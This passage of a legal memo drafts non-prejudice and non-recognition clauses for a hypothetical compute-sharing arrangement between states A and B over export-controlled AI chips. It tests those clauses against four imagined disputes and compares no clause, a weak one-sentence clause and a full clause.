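The closest precedent for B's problem is a 1988 agreement on Arctic navigation (Government of Canada, 1988). The United States promised to send icebreakers through waters "claimed by Canada to be internal" only with Canada's consent. Asking for consent would normally suggest that Canada's claim was valid, so the drafters attributed the claim to Canada and provided that neither the agreement "nor any practice thereunder" affected either government's position on the law of the sea. B faces a similar risk because every month it will do what a state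 under A's authority might do.

The 1998 competition agreement is closer in subject, since it concerns the regulation of companies abroad. Its preamble protects each side's position on jurisdiction from being affected by the agreement "or its implementation". Wording in a preamble guides interpretation, but it is easier to overlook than a numbered article.

The sentence on precedent adapts the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran. The Council decided that the deal's terms should not set precedents for other states or for principles of international law. The verbs about evidence come from the Antarctic Treaty. The draft also borrows a separate point from that treaty, that acts taking place while it is in force cannot "create any rights of sovereignty" (text published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, 1961).

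| Text of paragraph 10 | Reason |
|---|---|
| Nothing in this arrangement, in the talks since 1 September 2026 or in any act that carries the arrangement out, | It covers early emails and later inspections as well as the text. |
| including reports, inspections, automatic data, licence applications and acts of the operator or the developer, | These are the acts that a lawyer is most likely to cite. |
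| affects either party's legal position or objection, present or future, | "Either party's" protects A too. "Objection" protects B, whose position consists mostly of denials. |
| on any subject, including whose law governs the chips, remote access and the model. | The general words cover surprises, and the list proves what the parties disagreed about. |
| No such act is a basis for asserting, supporting or denying legal authority, or creates any, and neither party will cite one for that purpose. | The three verbs bar use as evidence by either party, and the final promise applies even in negotiations. |
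| Neither party relies on the other's cooperation as a statement about legal authority, and silence about the other's claims is not acceptance. | These words answer arguments from estoppel and acquiescence. |
| These terms set no precedent for a later agreement or for any other state, and are not evidence of what international law requires. | They address both the next negotiation and claims about custom. |
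| On any question of what this arrangement implies about legal authority, this paragraph prevails. It does not excuse a party from performing its promises. | B cannot use its reserved position to refuse an inspection. |
| It covers renewals and any cooperation while the parties discuss renewal, and continues after the arrangement ends. | A is most likely to make its argument after expiry. |

### The non-recognition clause

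A and B recognise each other as states, so paragraph 11 deals only with authority.

| Text of paragraph 11 | Reason |
|---|---|
| A party that answers a request, admits a visitor, observes a condition or applies for a licence does not thereby accept the other's authority | It names ordinary acts of cooperation that could look like obedience. |
| over the chips, the data centre, the model or any person. | "Any person" includes the operator's staff and B's evaluators. |
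| The same applies when the operator, the developer or B's evaluators do any of these things. | An evaluator may have to click "I agree" on terms that mention A's export law. |
| Annex E contains each party's own statement of the authority it claims and the claims it rejects. | It proves that B objected, without making A sign a denial of its own law. |
| This arrangement does not decide which statement is right. | A can still defend its law in its own courts. |

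B's two objections are not equally strong, so it should word its statement in Annex E carefully. The chips are on B's territory, but the model is on a server in A, and few states would deny that A can regulate a developer there. B could write: "A chip's origin gives A no authority over its use in B. A may regulate the developer in A's territory, but people in B do not need A's licence to use a computer or a model." With this wording, B concedes a point it would probably lose anyway and keeps the objection that matters to its evaluators.

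### Three versions of the text

For comparison, suppose the governments could have signed any of three versions, all with the same dates and paragraphs 1 to 5. The version with no clause contains nothing else. The weak version adds one sentence: "This arrangement is without prejudice to the parties' positions." The full version contains all eleven paragraphs.

Neither government has agreed to let a court decide whose law applies. The likely results below are therefore predictions of what an impartial tribunal would decide if both governments asked it to, or what A's own courts would decide if they heard the case. A reasonable lawyer could disagree with several of them.

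### A cites B's reports

In January 2028, after the arrangement has ended, A refuses to approve spare parts for the data centre until the operator applies for a licence covering all 20,000 chips. A argues that B accepted A's licensing power by sending twelve monthly reports.

Even with no clause, B would probably win, because paragraph 2 required it only to give A a number, but the outcome would depend on what the reports contained. A would have little to cite if B's officials listed only serial numbers. If they used A's template and filled in a column headed "licence number", A could argue that both governments treated the licences as valid. The conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly resolution on subsequent practice allow one party's conduct to be used as a supplementary means of interpreting a treaty. A could therefore cite the column without showing that the two governments had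 agreed on its meaning, though it would carry less weight.

The weak sentence helps B, and the International Court of Justice gave effect to similar words in the 1973 fisheries agreement. But those words were more specific, and the agreement also covered its own termination. A could argue that "this arrangement" means the text and not the reports, or that the reports show what B's position had always been. B should win if it can produce a written objection from before January 2027. Without one, A can question whether B had a position for the sentence to protect.

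With the full clause, B would almost certainly win. The reports are acts that carry out the arrangement, A may not use them even as supporting evidence, and Annex E records B's objection. A would also break its promise not to cite the reports if it relied on them. The remaining doubt concerns documents outside the arrangement, such as a private letter in which B's trade minister calls the chips "licensed", hoping to get the spare parts sooner.

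### B renews twice and stops objecting

Iran and six world powers renewed their first, temporary nuclear deal twice in 2014, according to OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. Suppose A and B renew their arrangement for 2028 and again for 2029.

During 2027, A acknowledges each report with a message that calls the chips "licensed equipment", and each time B replies that it does not accept the description. In January 2028 the official who wrote the replies changes jobs, and nobody in B answers the next 24 messages.

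Without a clause, the result is uncertain, but this situation gives A its best chance of establishing its authority. A put its claim directly to B's government, which knew how to object but stopped doing so. A tribunal could find that B had acquiesced, at least for these 20,000 chips. B would point to its twelve earlier objections and argue that two years of unanswered routine messages are too little to show that it changed its mind.

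In the weak version, the renewal documents matter most. If both governments signed the sentence again each year, B could argue that it reserved its position twice while it was otherwise silent, and would probably win. If they only exchanged emails extending the end date, A could argue that the sentence protected the position B held in 2027 and that B later abandoned it.

Under the full version, B's failure to repeat its objections is much less dangerous. Paragraph 9 required B to sign them again at each renewal, but paragraph 10 provides that silence is not acceptance, so B would probably win. Its position would be weaker if A had begun to claim something new in its messages, or if B had passed a law requiring local companies to obtain A's licences. A tribunal would give more weight to B's own law than to a standard sentence about silence.

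Messages to the operator are less of a problem. Under the US rule of November 2026, some suppliers must tell a recipient that a later change of use will need US authorisation, according to The National Law Review. If A had a similar rule, the operator might hold many such notices. B's government could hardly be expected to answer notices it never received, but it should reply to any that the operator forwards.

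B could have followed Britain's example and kept objecting. The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1974) records that Britain reserved its rights or rejected Iceland's planned limit in July and September 1971 and in March and July 1972, while continuing to offer talks. According to Hansard, when the British government promised after the judgment to respect the interim agreement, it repeated in the same sentence that the agreement was without prejudice to either side's legal position.

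### A third state cites the arrangement

State C makes the memory chips in the same servers. In 2028 it asks B for monthly reports and four inspections a year. It argues that B has already accepted that an exporter keeps authority over its components, and that the arrangement shows what international law now allows.

C would probably lose this argument in all three versions. An arrangement between A and B gives C no rights, and one example is not a general practice. The versions differ in how easily B can answer C. With no clause, B has to prove that it cooperated because it wanted to test a model and keep its chip supply, not because it felt legally obliged to. It may have internal memos that show this, but it may not want to publish them.

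The weak sentence shows that A and B had some disagreement. C can reply that they reserved their positions only towards each other. Canada and the United States dealt with this possibility in 1988 by mentioning their positions "regarding third parties".

In the full version, the parties deny that their terms are evidence of what international law requires, and C can read B's objection in Annex E if B publishes that annex. The denial does not bind C, which never signed it. But C would have trouble using the arrangement to prove a legal belief that B expressly rejected in it. The Security Council could go further in 2015 because UN members must carry out its decisions. It also noted that the sentence on precedent would remain in effect if the old sanctions on Iran returned, which supports keeping such a sentence in force after an arrangement fails.

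Some doubt remains, because similar arrangements with many other hosts would give C a pattern to cite. C could also refuse to sell memory chips unless B offers it the same terms.

### A prosecutes the operator

In July 2027 the operator rents 4,000 of the chips to a customer in State D. The customer is not in Annex C, so paragraph 4 allows the rental. But the customer's parent company is headquartered in a country that A restricts. In March 2028 A charges the operator with providing remote access without a licence and freezes its bank account in A.

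Without a clause, the operator would probably lose in A's courts, because in many countries an agreement between governments does not change the criminal law by itself. The operator could argue that A's own government had publicly accepted the rental, a defence that some legal systems recognise. B would have a good complaint against A for breaking paragraph 4, but the complaint would not unfreeze the account.

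The weak sentence could leave B and the operator worse off. A's prosecutors could argue that the arrangement preserved A's position, which had always been that such rentals need a licence. B could reply that reserving a position does not excuse A from its promise in paragraph 4. This is the better argument, but nothing in the weak sentence supports it. The 1998 competition agreement leaves companies similarly exposed. It preserves both sides' positions on jurisdiction, lets an authority that has deferred a case take it up again later, and requires neither side to change its laws.

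In the full version, the operator should win if A has issued the exemption that paragraph 6 requires. Paragraphs 10 and 11 allow both governments to accept the exemption, by letting A regard it as relief from a valid licensing rule and B regard it as a promise not to prosecute under a rule that never applied. Those two paragraphs do not give the operator a defence.

The United States used its own law in this way to carry out the interim deal with Iran. The US Treasury and State Departments' *Guidance Relating to the Provision of Certain Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2014) listed the sanctions that the government would not impose for six months and the statutory waivers it had issued. The relief generally covered only transactions that companies began and completed within the period, so a sale that ran a week over could lose its protection. The government also kept the power to punish earlier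 conduct, and to revoke the relief if Iran broke its commitments. Paragraphs 4 and 6 are more generous to companies because they cover each day's use during the term, even if the rental contract runs into 2028. The operator would still need another legal basis for continuing after 31 December.

The words "or later" in paragraph 6 matter because A brought the charge after the arrangement had ended. In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council made a similar promise to people doing business with Iran. If the old sanctions returned, they would not apply retroactively to business that had been consistent with the deal and the Council's resolutions.

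A state can also write this protection into its general law. Under Iceland's 1948 fisheries law, which the International Court of Justice quotes, the government could enforce its fishing regulations only as far as its agreements with other countries allowed. If A's export statute contained a similar provision, the operator could rely on paragraph 4 directly in A's courts. Such protection lasts only as long as the agreement. In 1949 Iceland gave two years' notice to end a treaty that had limited its exclusive fishing zone to three miles.

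If A never issued the exemption, the operator would have almost as little protection as it would without the clause, so paragraph 6 lets B withhold its reports until A issues it. Even a valid exemption would not cover other offences, such as lying to A's officials about who the customer was.

### The twelve results

| Dispute | No clause | Weak clause | Full clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cites B's reports as acceptance of its licensing power | B probably wins because it only supplied numbers. References to licences in the reports would weaken its case. | B probably wins if it had already objected in writing. A can argue that the sentence does not cover the reports. | B almost certainly wins because A may not use the reports even as supporting evidence. A separate letter could still harm B. |
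| B renews twice and stops objecting | Uncertain. A has 24 unanswered messages, and B has its earlier objections. | B probably wins if both sides signed the sentence again. An email that only changed the end date would leave more doubt. | B probably wins because it restated its objections at each renewal. New claims by A, or a new law in B, could change this. |
| C cites the arrangement as precedent | C probably loses because one arrangement is not a general practice. B has to prove why it cooperated. | C probably loses, but can argue that A and B reserved their positions only towards each other. | C very probably loses because B's objection is on record. Many similar arrangements would help C somewhat. |
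| A prosecutes the operator for a rental that the arrangement allowed | The operator probably loses in A's courts, although some recognise a defence based on official assurances. B has a good complaint against A. | The operator probably loses, and B's complaint is weaker because A can say that it reserved its licensing claim. | The operator probably wins if A issued the exemption. Without it, the reservations give the operator no defence. |
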